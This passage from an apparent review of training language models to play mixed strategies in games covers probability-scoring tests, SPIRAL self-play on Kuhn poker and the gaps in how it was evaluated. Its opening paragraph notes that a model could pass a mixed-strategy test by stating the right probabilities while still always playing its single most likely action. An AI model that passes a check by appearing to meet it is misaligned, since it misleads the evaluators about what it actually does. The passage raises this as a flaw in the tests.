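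When a model is asked to write down a mixed strategy, there is a best answer, so ordinary training can reward it. But these tests score only the stated probabilities and don't require the model to draw an action from them. Given what Jang and colleagues found about describing a distribution and drawing from it, a model could pass such a test and still play its most likely action every time. It would need a random-number tool to play the mix it wrote down.

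Other training does use actual play. In *GIFT* (2026), models choose single actions in classic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, which have pure equilibria, so a model need not learn to mix. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models by self-play on noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn's three-card poker, which does require mixing. After training on all three games, a model with 4 billion parameters won 54 per cent of its Kuhn poker games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, up from 22 per cent before training. Its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0 to 44.5.

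These win rates measure real play, but only against particular opponents, as in Littman's first two soccer tests. They do not show how often the model bluffs with the Jack or how much a prepared opponent could win from it, although both are easy to calculate in a game this small. The training also set the penalty for departing from a reference policy to zero, and self-play without such a penalty tends to cycle. During training the model won 51 to 52 per cent of games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier. Steady improvement would produce that result, but so could a cycle in which each version beats the one before.

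Jang and colleagues propose, but have not yet tried, scoring groups of replies together, so that the reward depends on the whole distribution of a model's answers. Repeating a single answer would then no longer be the best policy.
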